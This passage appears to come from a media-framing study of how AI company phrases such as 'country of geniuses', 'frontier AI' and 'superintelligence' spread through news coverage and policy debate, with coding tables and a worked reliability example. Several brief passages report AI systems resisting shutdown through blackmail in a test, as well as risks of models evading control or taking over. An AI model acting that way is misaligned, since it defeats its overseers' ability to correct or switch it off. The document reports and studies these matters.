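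Naming three people leaves unclear which of their statements the speech relied on. Amodei's 2024 essay and his Paris statement, published the day von der Leyen spoke at the summit there, both fit the date, but neither closely matches the content. Amodei was forecasting systems that outperform Nobel Prize winners, which goes well beyond approaching human reasoning, and he allowed in the essay that they might take much longer than 2026. If he was the source, the Commission lowered the level of ability and removed the doubt about timing. The disclosed list of sources would show which statements to compare, but it might not settle where the claim came from, because officials answering a request for evidence may look for support that the speechwriter never used.

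The letter's signatories called the forecast "unscientific and inaccurate" and described the executives' claims as marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology rather than empirical evidence and formal proof". RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reported on 10 November 2025 that more than 70 signatories wanted von der Leyen to retract the statement and seek impartial scientific evidence. A week later, the letter had more than 200 signatories, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025).

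The signatories objected to both the forecast's accuracy and its sources. They asked for too much proof of its accuracy. No one can formally prove when a technology will arrive, and a financial interest in a forecast doesn't make it false. AI progress in 2026, particularly in mathematics and programming, has also supported von der Leyen's forecast much more than the letter's criticism of it.

The complaint about sources is stronger, and it doesn't depend on whether the forecast was right. All three men run companies that gain if governments expect rapid progress and spend accordingly. The Commission could have asked independent researchers too, or at least kept the word "some". CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* summarises the signatories' concern that unverified claims would distort policy and damage the Commission's credibility as a regulator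 of AI.

Shrishak and Birhane's concerns extended beyond the speech to the AI Continent plan, the Commission's programme for building up European AI, which assumes that the next generation of models will bring a leap in capability. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, where Shrishak works, warned that von der Leyen was close to enabling a large speculative bubble, fed in part by "baseless AI hype" (The National, 2025). Barr had raised a similar possibility in his incremental scenario, but he did not accuse anybody of hype for profit.

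### Amodei in the House of Lords

Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who is not a minister, opened a debate on superintelligent AI in Britain's House of Lords on 29 January 2026, three days after Fortune reported on Amodei's second essay. According to the transcript published by Westminster Brief, he quoted Amodei's warning that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". He then described what Amodei calls "powerful AI" as systems "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist".

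Amodei wrote those words about the 50 million inhabitants of his literal country of geniuses. Hunt, or whoever supplied him with the quotation, applied them to AI systems and left out the country. A search for "geniuses" would not find his speech, but the combination of Nobel Prize winner, statesman and technologist is unusual enough to identify Amodei as the source. Hunt thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support, so he may have taken the wording from its briefing for the debate, which would be worth checking.

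Hunt gave the warning without using the phrase. In his next sentence he named biological weapons that could kill millions of people or, in the worst case, end all life on Earth. He then quoted the UK's AI Security Institute on "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" and urged the government to seek an international agreement. He also praised AI's benefits for the economy and public services, so the speech is coded for opportunity as well as capability and risk. The harms coded are biological weapons, loss of control and autonomous weapons.

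A bishop who spoke later in the debate drew on Amodei's first essay instead, and said he "writes optimistically of 'machines of love and grace'". The bishop misquoted the title, "Machines of Loving Grace", but described the essay fairly. Peers therefore heard two quite different accounts of Amodei's views in the same debate. The bishop also mentioned AI systems that had threatened their programmers with blackmail to avoid being switched off. In Anthropic's test, the target was a fictional executive rather than a programmer.

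The bishop added a line, credited to Thomas Aquinas but written by Descartes, that great minds can produce the worst vices as well as the highest virtues. That caveat would make a useful footnote to "geniuses".

Another peer took a definition of superintelligence from Google DeepMind, whose researchers rank AI on five levels by comparison with human abilities. Unlike Amodei's phrase, this scale distinguishes levels of ability, so the peer could say that general AI was still at the first level while AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had reached the fifth in its narrow field.

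Baroness Lloyd replied for the government. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that she began with the "transformative potential" of "advanced AI" for science, public services and economic growth. This is opportunity framing, but her next sentence starts with "However", so a coder should not treat the opening as her whole position. "Advanced AI" could refer to almost anything from current chatbots to superintelligence, so a minister can use the term without committing the government to a forecast.

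### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's clash with the US military in early 2026 gave officials a reason to turn the company's language against it. According to an opinion piece critical of the company in Small Wars Journal (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in February that the military have unrestricted use of Claude, including for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and President Trump then told federal agencies to phase out its products. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued the government on 9 March.

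A web search on the dispute found no official using "country of geniuses". A search of court filings, press briefings and full interview transcripts would be more reliable.

At least one official used a different Anthropic term, "constitution". Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told the *All In* podcast that the company's model might have a "policy bias based on their constitution, their culture, their people". Semafor quotes him as saying he therefore did not want Lockheed Martin using the model to design weapons for him, though he did not object to Boeing using it for commercial jets.

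"Constitution" is Anthropic's name for the document that sets out the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. The company presents it as a safeguard, but Michael used the company's word to describe a defect that could end up in a weapon. His remark is therefore risk framing, with compromised weapons design as the harm.

"A country of geniuses" could also have supported Michael's argument. A country needs a government, so an official could have asked why a private company should govern this one and decide what the military may do with it. Amodei had made part of that case in January, when he listed AI companies among those who might misuse powerful AI to seize power. But the phrase was a forecast of future AI, and Michael was complaining about a supplier whose existing product came with a written set of values he didn't trust.

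## How news coverage used the phrase

Journalists took up Amodei's phrase more readily than legislators or officials did. The searches covering Congress and governments found two people outside Anthropic who used it, a witness and a central banker. A hand-collected set of news coverage includes thirteen articles that use it, and a search of a full news archive would certainly find many more.

The set has fifteen articles, of which thirteen use the phrase and two cover the same events without it. They came from web searches, so they show how particular reporters handled the phrase, but their proportions can't be generalized to all coverage. One coder read each headline and the first body paragraph containing the phrase. Every such paragraph counts as capability framing because the phrase describes an ability, so the paragraph's other content is more informative.

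### After the first essay

Business Insider's *Here's how Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defines artificial general intelligence* (2024) appeared two days after the essay. It mostly restates his definition in bullet points and ends with the phrase as the definition "in a nutshell". It frames powerful AI only in terms of capability, describing what it would be able to do and noting that it might arrive as early as 2026.

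Sherwood News' *Another AI manifesto just dropped*, published the following week, describes the country of geniuses as "rapidly speeding up scientific discoveries". This is opportunity framing, because the codes are based on what a passage says the system would do, whether or not the writer believes it. The writer was plainly unconvinced and complained that Amodei had left out creativity and curiosity.

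A search for the phrase would miss The Verge's *Anthropic’s CEO thinks AI will lead to a utopia* (2024), which discusses the same essay at length. The Verge called the essay "a pitch for investors" and noted that Anthropic was reportedly hoping to raise money at a $40 billion valuation. It also counted only one mention of alignment and none of safety, so at least one journalist noticed at the time how little warning the essay contained. The four framing categories don't fit this article well. The headline counts as "opportunity" because it contains the word "utopia", but the article's main argument is about why a chief executive would promise one.

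### During 2025

The phrase returned to the news in January 2025, when Amodei attended the World Economic Forum in Davos and told CNBC that "AGI" was a marketing term and that he preferred "country of geniuses in a data center". Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei claims AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything"* presented the phrase as his replacement for "AGI". So did an Ars Technica report, which Kowatek reposted as *Anthropic chief says AI could surpass “almost all humans at almost everything”*. Business Insider put the phrase in a headline, which Best of AI's *Anthropic CEO says AGI is a marketing term* (2025) lists under 22 January.

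These articles use the phrase as a name for future systems. Amodei also said in Davos that once people could no longer rely on their labour for income and self-worth, "we're all going to have to sit down and figure it out". Windows Central quoted this just before the paragraph containing the phrase, so if the window had been one paragraph wider, the code would have included economic disruption.

404 Media's report, which quoted Amodei's January essay on export controls, is the only one in the set to put rivalry beside the phrase.

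In February, two outlets reported Amodei's statement on the Paris AI summit very differently. In the headline of VentureBeat's report, reposted as Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns*, Amodei "warns" that AI will match a country of geniuses by 2026. The verb implies a danger, but the headline mentions only an ability and a date. The date is also too definite, since the report gives 2026 or 2027 and Amodei had allowed until 2030. The code is "risk, harm unspecified", though another coder could reasonably choose "capability", because "warn" can also mean to give advance notice.

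Euronews (2025) reported that Amodei was disappointed that the summit had not done more about the risks of AGI, a term he dislikes. It conveyed his complaint better than the other report did. Neither report's opening account of the statement mentioned the sentence in which Anthropic linked the phrase to upheaval in the labour market.

A profile of Amodei in Bloomberg Businessweek that spring has the most balanced paragraph in the set, and the only one with both a specific benefit and a specific harm. After quoting the phrase, the magazine explained in one extra sentence that such AI could cure cancer but "might also cause most of the world's population to lose their livelihoods".

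The profile opens in mid-February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when Anthropic's safety staff told Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons. They offered to work for 72 hours without sleep to settle the question. He told them to take longer, and after almost a week they decided that the model was less capable than they had feared. Despite opening with this story, Businessweek explained the phrase through medicine and work. It also reported that sceptics suspect companies of talking about danger to make their technology look more powerful. The Verge had suspected that Amodei's promises served much the same purpose.

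### The geniuses as a product

AFP's *Anthropic says looking to power European tech with hiring push* (2025) reports on Anthropic's expansion in Europe, where it planned 100 new jobs, and draws on an interview that its product chief, Mike Krieger, gave at a Paris trade fair in June 2025. AFP wrote that Krieger thought Anthropic was on track to match Amodei's prediction that it would "offer customers access to" a country of geniuses by 2026 or 2027, "within limits". He called the latest models "genius-level at some very specific things" and expected them to need plenty of human coordination for another year.

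Amodei's definition does not mention customers and leaves open whom the geniuses would work for. AFP's wording implies that they would work for customers and makes them sound like a service with a release date. AFP's paragraph is labeled only "capability" because offering customers a service does not amount to claiming that they will benefit, but this is a close call. AFP did report a warning from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's side of the debate that AI acting independently could soon endanger humanity. The warning appeared well before the phrase, in a passage about safety, and readers had no reason to connect the two.

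### Semafor's preview of the hearing

Later that month, Jack Clark testified to the House committee on China. Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025), published that morning, doesn't contain the phrase. Semafor wrote that the United States was poised to win the AI race but would also have to overcome "security and safety challenges". The rest of the article is about China's advantage in building power plants and Clark's view that American companies should build most of their infrastructure at home.

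Semafor reported Clark's argument without the phrase "country of geniuses", which suggests that a reporter can summarise his position well without it. This is weak evidence that the reporter preferred the argument to the phrase, because the article draws on an interview from before the hearing, and Clark may not have used the phrase in it. The article also gives little warning about AI. It mentions "safety challenges", which falls under "risk, harm unspecified", and omits Anthropic's blackmail test.

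### After the second essay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Axios an advance copy of his January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI. The headline of the resulting article called the essay a "warning to the world", and the article introduced the phrase with the words "Amodei's concerns flow from". Both the headline and the introduction fall under the code "risk, harm unspecified". In a bullet point directly below the introduction, Axios explained that the machines could produce anything from words or videos to "biological agents or weapons systems". Amodei's definition doesn't mention weapons in either essay, so Axios added that danger when it explained the phrase. A coder who treated the bullet as part of the paragraph would name weapons as the harm.

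The next day Newser condensed Axios's article, with the phrase and the "most serious threat in a century" in the same paragraph.

Fortune's headline of 27 January for *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead emphasised AI's capability: "Every AI cluster will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners". Amodei had asked readers to suppose a country of, say, 50 million people in order to think about the risks. The headline turned this supposition into a forecast and applied it to every cluster of computers.

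The article's first sentence, by contrast, links the phrase to "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. Quiroz-Gutierrez added in parentheses that Amodei had not said which threat from a century ago he meant. This misreads Amodei, who meant that there might have been no threat as serious for a hundred years.

The phrase "national security threat" indicates who should worry but not what might happen. The article explains three paragraphs later that the country could take over the world itself, help a bad actor do so, or cause mass unemployment. Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted Amodei's estimate that it would have "a fairly good shot" at a takeover if it chose to try, but also wrote that such brainpower would put the world at risk "merely by existing", which drops the condition. Readers who got that far learned most of the essay's warnings, some of them slightly exaggerated,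 but the headline contained none of them.

Another Fortune (2026) article published that day said headlines about the essay had "somewhat understandably" focused on its risks. If so, Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline was unusual, and the phrase may be part of the reason. None of the three headlines in the set that contain the phrase mentions a harm. A headline that mentions fifty million geniuses probably has no room for a second striking idea.

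News coverage soon used the phrase without the national security threat. On 14 February Fortune (2026) covered Amodei's interview with Dwarkesh Patel, who had asked why Anthropic didn't spend more aggressively if it expected a "country of geniuses". Amodei answered that he was confident about the technology but less certain when the revenue would follow, and that even a slight miscalculation could sink the company. The risk in the article comes from buying too many computers too early, not from AI, so the article is coded as "capability".

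### Did the mix change?

The first table gives the codes for all fifteen articles. A dash marks a missing code.

| Article | Date | Headline | Paragraph with the phrase, besides capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Insider | October 2024 | None | Nothing |
| Sherwood News | October 2024 | None | Opportunity |
| The Verge | October 2024 | Opportunity | No phrase |
| Windows Central | January 2025 | Capability | Nothing |
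| Ars Technica, on Kowatek | January 2025 | Capability | Nothing |
| Business Insider, listed by Best of AI | January 2025 | Capability | – |
| 404 Media | 2025 | – | Rivalry |
| VentureBeat, on Kowatek | February 2025 | Capability; risk, harm unspecified | Risk, harm unspecified |
| Bloomberg Businessweek | Spring 2025 | – | Opportunity; risk (lost livelihoods) |
| AFP | June 2025 | None | Nothing |
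| Semafor | June 2025 | Rivalry | No phrase |
| Axios | January 2026 | Risk, harm unspecified | Risk, harm unspecified |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez | January 2026 | Capability | Risk (national security threat) |
| Newser | January 2026 | – | Risk (national security threat) |
| Fortune | February 2026 | – | Nothing |

The second table counts the paragraphs by period. It leaves out Newser, which repeats Axios. One paragraph can appear in more than one row.

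| | October 2024 | 2025 | From 26 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs coded | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Capability only | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Opportunity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rivalry | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Risk, harm unspecified | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk (lost livelihoods) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Risk (national security threat) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Risk framing appears in two of the eight paragraphs from before the second essay and two of the three from after it. These numbers are far too small to establish a change. If the four risk paragraphs had fallen at random among the eleven, at least two would have been among the last three about 28 percent of the time.

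The occasion for each article is more informative. Both paragraphs from 2026 that mention risk are in reports on an essay about danger, and the one from an article not about the essay does not mention risk. The warnings from 2025 come from a report on a critical statement and a long profile that had room for a warning. Reporters apparently took their framing from whatever Amodei was talking about that week, or from their own subject, and used the phrase to convey scale. None of the eleven paragraphs mentions loss of control.

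### Collecting a fair sample

Spelling affects a search of the news, as it did with the House transcript. Only three of the thirteen articles have coded passages that match the essay's exact wording, with "datacenter" as one word, and two of those are from October 2024. A search for that wording alone would return mostly the earliest and mildest coverage. Most American outlets write "data center", AFP's copy has "data centre", and Fortune's February article puts only "country of geniuses" in quotation marks. A search for "country of geniuses" would still miss 404 Media's quotation, which has "countries".

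Republished stories distort a count in the opposite direction. The Ars Technica report also appeared on Kowatek and in Slashdot's *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'*, and AFP's story appeared on a site about space. Researchers should count every copy to estimate how many readers met the phrase, but they should count each original only once to study how journalists chose to frame it, because people who repost a story don't make that choice again.

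If Newser's near-copy is included, three of the four paragraphs from the latest period mention risk, and the probability of a split at least that lopsided falls from 28 to about 15 percent. This makes the evidence seem stronger, although no additional reporter has looked at the essay.

The omission of articles without the phrase is harder to fix. A better sample would start from an event, such as the publication of the January 2026 essay, and include everything a fixed list of outlets published about it within a week. The researcher would mark which articles use the phrase and compare them with the rest. If the articles without it named more harms, that would suggest the phrase takes the place of a warning, though less worried reporters might also like the phrase more.

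### Would a second coder agree?

One person assigned the codes in the tables, and several were close calls. A larger study would have two people code the same articles without consulting each other, then calculate how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce. The usual measure for two coders is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here is an invented example. Two coders read 40 articles and decide whether each paragraph contains risk framing. They agree on 32, so their observed agreement is 32/40 = 0.8. Suppose that each of them answers "yes" half the time. Two people doing this at random would both say "yes" in a quarter of cases and both say "no" in another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5. Then

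kappa = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

The coders' agreement is 60 percent of the way from chance to perfect. Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote a standard textbook on content analysis, recommends at least 0.8 on a closely related measure for firm conclusions and about 0.67 for tentative ones. By that standard, 0.6 is enough for a pilot study. The researcher could cautiously report a very large difference, but not a rise in risk framing from, say, 40 to 50 percent of articles, since the coders disagreed about 20 percent of them. The sensible next step would be to read the eight disputed paragraphs, rewrite the rule that caused the disagreements and test it on new articles. A rule about the verb "warns" might settle several of the disputes.

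The researcher should calculate kappa separately for each code, because chance alone can produce high raw agreement on a rare code. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each coder applies "rivalry" to only a tenth of the paragraphs. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree on 32 of 40, as before, kappa is slightly below zero, so they did no better than two people guessing at those rates. Even high agreement doesn't make the codes correct, since both coders may read the same unstated warning into an article.

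### A model for a larger count

Jure Leskovec, Lars Backstrom and Jon Kleinberg showed in *Meme-tracking and the Dynamics of the News Cycle* (2009) how to follow short phrases through 90 million articles and posts. They collected these from 1.6 million news sites and blogs during the last three months of the 2008 US presidential campaign.

The main technical problem was that people rarely repeat a quotation exactly. The researchers extracted text in quotation marks and linked each shorter phrase to longer ones that contained nearly the same words. They then removed the weakest links until the phrases separated into groups, each linked to a single long version. This let them count the many variants of Sarah Palin's remark about "palling around with terrorists" as one item. Attention to a phrase typically peaked in blogs about two and a half hours after it peaked in the news media. Only about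 3.5 percent of the phrases moved from blogs to the news.

The same method would group "data center", "data centre" and "inside a datacenter" without anyone listing the variants first. It would need some changes for this phrase. The researchers discarded quotations of fewer than four words, which would exclude "country of geniuses" when it appears alone, as in Fortune's February article. They also studied phrases that rise and fade within days, whereas Amodei's has come back with each new essay, interview or summit for two years, so it would be a mistake to look for a single peak.

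A count of this kind would show when and where the phrase appeared, and two coders could then judge the framing in a random sample of the originals. The collection should include podcast transcripts as well as news sites and blogs, because Fortune's February article came from a question that Patel asked aloud.

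## How other company phrases compare

Amodei's phrase usually reached policymakers without a warning. Its wording may be the reason, but the same thing might happen to any phrase that AI companies use with governments. Comparing it with "the Intelligence Age", "frontier AI", "superintelligence" and "pace the frontier" helps distinguish between these explanations. Company leaders have done much to shape what all four now mean in policy debate, although "superintelligence" is older than any of the companies and academics helped define "frontier AI".

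### "The Intelligence Age"

Sam Altman published the essay *The Intelligence Age* on his blog on 23 September 2024, a few weeks before Amodei published his. Altman (2024) predicted that within a couple of decades people would do things that "would have seemed like magic to our grandparents". He presented the Intelligence Age as the successor to the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages. The phrase names a period of history, so it conveys even less about the technology than Amodei's does. It suggests that intelligence will matter as much as factories once did, but doesn't indicate how many AIs there will be or what they will be able to do.

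In the full text, which Cyzone's *Sam Altman最新雄文* reproduces with a Chinese translation, Altman warned that the dawn of the Intelligence Age brings "very complex and extremely high-stakes challenges" and that it "will not be an entirely positive story". The first of these sentences contains the phrase "the Intelligence Age", so a coder could enter "risk, harm unspecified" from that sentence alone. Amodei's summary of his definition never received that code. But Altman also used his phrase in the next paragraph to frame the age as an opportunity, saying that massive prosperity would be one of its defining features.

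The essay does not discuss loss of control, and the most specific harm it describes comes from having too little AI. Heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reported Altman's warning that if AI remained scarce, wars could break out over it and it could become a tool for the rich. His remedy was more chips and more energy, both of which OpenAI already needed. He also expected significant changes in the labour market, good and bad, but thought that most jobs would change more slowly than people expect.

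Editors were more interested in "superintelligence" than in "the Intelligence Age". *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Morris, 2024) mentions the Intelligence Age in the text, but its headline is about superintelligence, which Altman had brought up in a single sentence. The heise online headline uses "age of intelligence", so a search for Altman's exact words would miss it.

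OpenAI brought the phrase "the Intelligence Age" to the White House on 13 March 2025, a week after Anthropic's filing, in its response to the request for comments on the AI Action Plan. OpenAI credited Altman with writing that "we are at the doorstep of the next leap in prosperity: the Intelligence Age". The credit shows that the phrase came from Altman's essay, but the sentence combines two separate parts of it. Altman had used the words about a doorstep and a leap in prosperity to introduce his explanation of why AI had started to work so well. OpenAI joined them to "the Intelligence Age" and left out his mention of high-stakes challenges.

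In its next sentence, OpenAI did mention threats, calling for "freedom of intelligence" and for protecting people's access to AI from both autocratic powers and layers of laws and bureaucracy. The paragraph therefore frames AI in terms of opportunity and rivalry, with regulation as a second obstacle. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had previously paired its phrase with a warning, which it dropped the first time it used the phrase in a major submission to the new administration.

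Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He stressed the danger of falling behind and said that requiring government approval before companies could release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. In May 2023 he had warned a different Senate panel that if this technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and had suggested a new agency to license the most capable models. This change in what he asked for matters more than the phrase "the Intelligence Age". As with Clark's testimony, tracing the phrase through the 2025 hearing means searching his written statement and the transcript separately.

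OpenAI was still using the phrase in 2026, when it published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of proposals for sharing the gains from AI and helping people whose work it disrupts. A reader could infer from the call for an industrial policy that the new age will cause economic problems. But the title doesn't mention any, so a coder would enter "capability".

### "Frontier AI"

Two groups defined frontier AI in July 2023, but only one included danger in its definition. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues who included academics and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft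 and OpenAI announced an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which defined frontier models as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones.

The difference becomes important as models age. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous after a competitor releases a better one, so it remains a frontier model under the researchers' definition but would stop being one under the Forum's. A highly capable but harmless model would be a frontier model only under the Forum's definition.

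The British government used the term for its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments including those of the United States and China described frontier AI mainly by ability, as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, which is close to the companies' version. Danger was no longer part of the definition, but the governments wrote in the same sentence that particular safety risks arise at the frontier. They went on to mention misuse, unintended problems of control and the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

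The researchers' definition was also hard for legislators to use, because a company can't know whether a model has dangerous capabilities until it has built and tested it. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested that regulators could use computing power as a rough substitute, and gave 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) as an example. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI used the same figure as the threshold above which developers had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but California then used the figure in its 2025 law on frontier AI.

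The Californian law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. That definition contains no warning, but the law also requires large developers to explain how they deal with "catastrophic risk". It defines this as the risk of a model contributing to very serious harm, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and lists a model evading its developer's control as one way this could happen. Journalists can therefore write about "frontier models" without mentioning the risks that companies must address to comply with the law.

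The Trump administration has used "frontier" in two senses, sometimes in the same document. The Action Plan of July 2025 opens with a quotation from the president about "a new frontier of scientific discovery" and American technological dominance, which treats AI as a territory to explore and claim. Later, a passage on cyberattacks and weapons appears under a heading about evaluating national security risks in "frontier models", meaning the most advanced AI models.

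Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the text of a November order on AI and science, also uses the first sense. In it, Trump wrote that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI, and called AI "an important frontier" of science. This language frames AI as a rivalry, but it is not a use of "frontier AI", and a researcher who searched for "frontier" alone would count it by mistake. The following month's order, in Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins "United States leadership". It targeted state AI laws, including California's.

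The more technical sense returned in June 2026, this time linked to a danger, when Trump signed an order that created a category of "covered frontier models". *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, says that the order frames AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". An attack vector is a route by which a hacker gets into a system, so the harm is specific but narrower than at Bletchley. The briefing also says that the order expands voluntary national security oversight of advanced models but does not require licensing or approval before release. The administration was therefore relying mainly on companies' cooperation to address the harm.

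"Frontier AI" has kept its association with danger better than "the Intelligence Age" has, probably in part because officials use it to decide which models to test or regulate. They have little reason to single out the most advanced models for scrutiny unless they think those models could do harm. When officials are talking about national ambition instead of selecting models, as in the Genesis order, they can use "frontier" just as well without implying danger.

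### "Superintelligence"

The idea of superintelligence included a warning about control from early on. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out that condition when they quote him.

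The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term "superintelligence" widely known with his 2014 book of that name. Much of the book is about how people might lose control of such a system and how they could prevent that. Yet he defined the word purely by ability, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. A coder who had only this definition would enter "capability", as for Amodei's phrase.

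The association of superintelligence with danger came from what Bostrom and others wrote alongside the definition. Over time, the word itself seems to have taken on that association, a process Entman, citing Gamson, described for "affirmative action". When Beall and Tokuda spoke in the House of superintelligence as a threat, at least some listeners probably understood why, although Torres treated it as a prize.

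AI companies have used the word "superintelligence" both to warn and to promise. When OpenAI formed a team in July 2023 to work on controlling superintelligence, it warned that such AI could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". In his September 2024 essay, Altman wrote, with an exclamation mark, that superintelligence might arrive in a few thousand days. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone in July 2025, although he also mentioned new safety concerns. The word "personal" makes superintelligence sound like a product that people own, much as AFP made Amodei's geniuses sound like a service with customers.

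Opponents continued to use "superintelligence" in its older sense. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reproduces an October 2025 statement that calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety reported that 50,000 people had signed it, including leading AI scientists. The signatories did not have to explain the danger in the demand itself, because calling for a prohibition implies that superintelligence is dangerous, and the condition about control indicates how.

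### What the September 2026 order changed

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the US government to use "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general, in *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order's main instruction, quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), is that agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", and "will not acknowledge" the old terms. It covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents.

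Trump did not try to change the law with the order. A president can decide what agencies call something, but only Congress can change the wording of a statute. According to Inside the Suits, the order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence to define Super Intelligence. It also lets agencies leave existing documents unchanged, so older orders and plans keep their titles, and it sets no deadline for switching. Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals, describes the result as a terminology challenge for compliance managers. They have to deal with agencies that write "SI" and laws that use "AI" to mean the same thing.

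The law might still change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. The proposed legislation was therefore due on 28 November, and it would have no legal force unless Congress passed it.

The definition matters because the existing definition of AI is so broad. The version that federal documents usually cite covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set, which includes email spam filters. Millions of people were already using such filters when Bostrom's book came out, though nobody had built a superintelligence in his sense.

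This makes a ban on superintelligence harder to write. The word had a fairly settled meaning, so it looked easier to use in a bill than "a country of geniuses". A bill that used it now would need to define it, or a court might have to decide whether the ban covered the spam filter. Opponents of a ban could also point out that the government already uses something called Super Intelligence every day.

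Trump presented the new name as praise. On 4 December he said, "It's not artificial, it's super" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). He also said that it might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". Coders could reasonably label the second remark "risk, harm unspecified". It may show that some of the old association with danger remains, or he may have been joking about the word "super".

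The events surrounding the order gave more warning of AI's risks than its name did. Trump signed it hours after a White House lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders about the risks of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026). The same day, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the president that also has "Super Intelligence" in its name. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Officials therefore used the term for both safety commitments and the announcement of a new era, but someone who read only the order's title would learn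 about the era and not the commitments.

Parts of the government have also been slow to stop using "AI". Three days after the order, a menu on the White House website still included the phrase "Lead the World in AI", Inside the Suits noted. In early December, Giella found some agencies still using "AI", although Trump had called people who don't use his term "the enemy".

The companies still use the term in its older sense. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who warned that superintelligence was coming soon and that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is AI that builds better AI, which is essentially Good's argument from 1965. A federal official who searches for "superintelligence" today might find Wang's warning next to a press release about a schools competition. Counts of the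 term from before and after the order are therefore not directly comparable. A rise in official uses after September 2026 would be evidence that agencies were following instructions, but not that they had become more worried.

### "Pace the frontier"

"Pacing the frontier" differs from the other phrases because it names an action. It has become closely associated with Amodei, who used it in the titles of two essays in the autumn of 2026, but he was not the first to use it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement eventually signed by 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei signed it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) linked the words "pacing the frontier" to the statement's website, so his use of the phrase clearly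 derives from the statement.

In the same short text, the July signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of progress accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, because its competitors would carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody would be better off cooperating but each does better individually by refusing.

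The signatories asked for the tools for pacing and the "option to buy time", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories may have had the regulatory climate in mind. The government had recently used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models and had delayed the full release of one of OpenAI's. Some signatories were blunter in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI used Good's term "intelligence explosion", writing of a "deadly race" towards one and saying that people must coordinate to slow it down.

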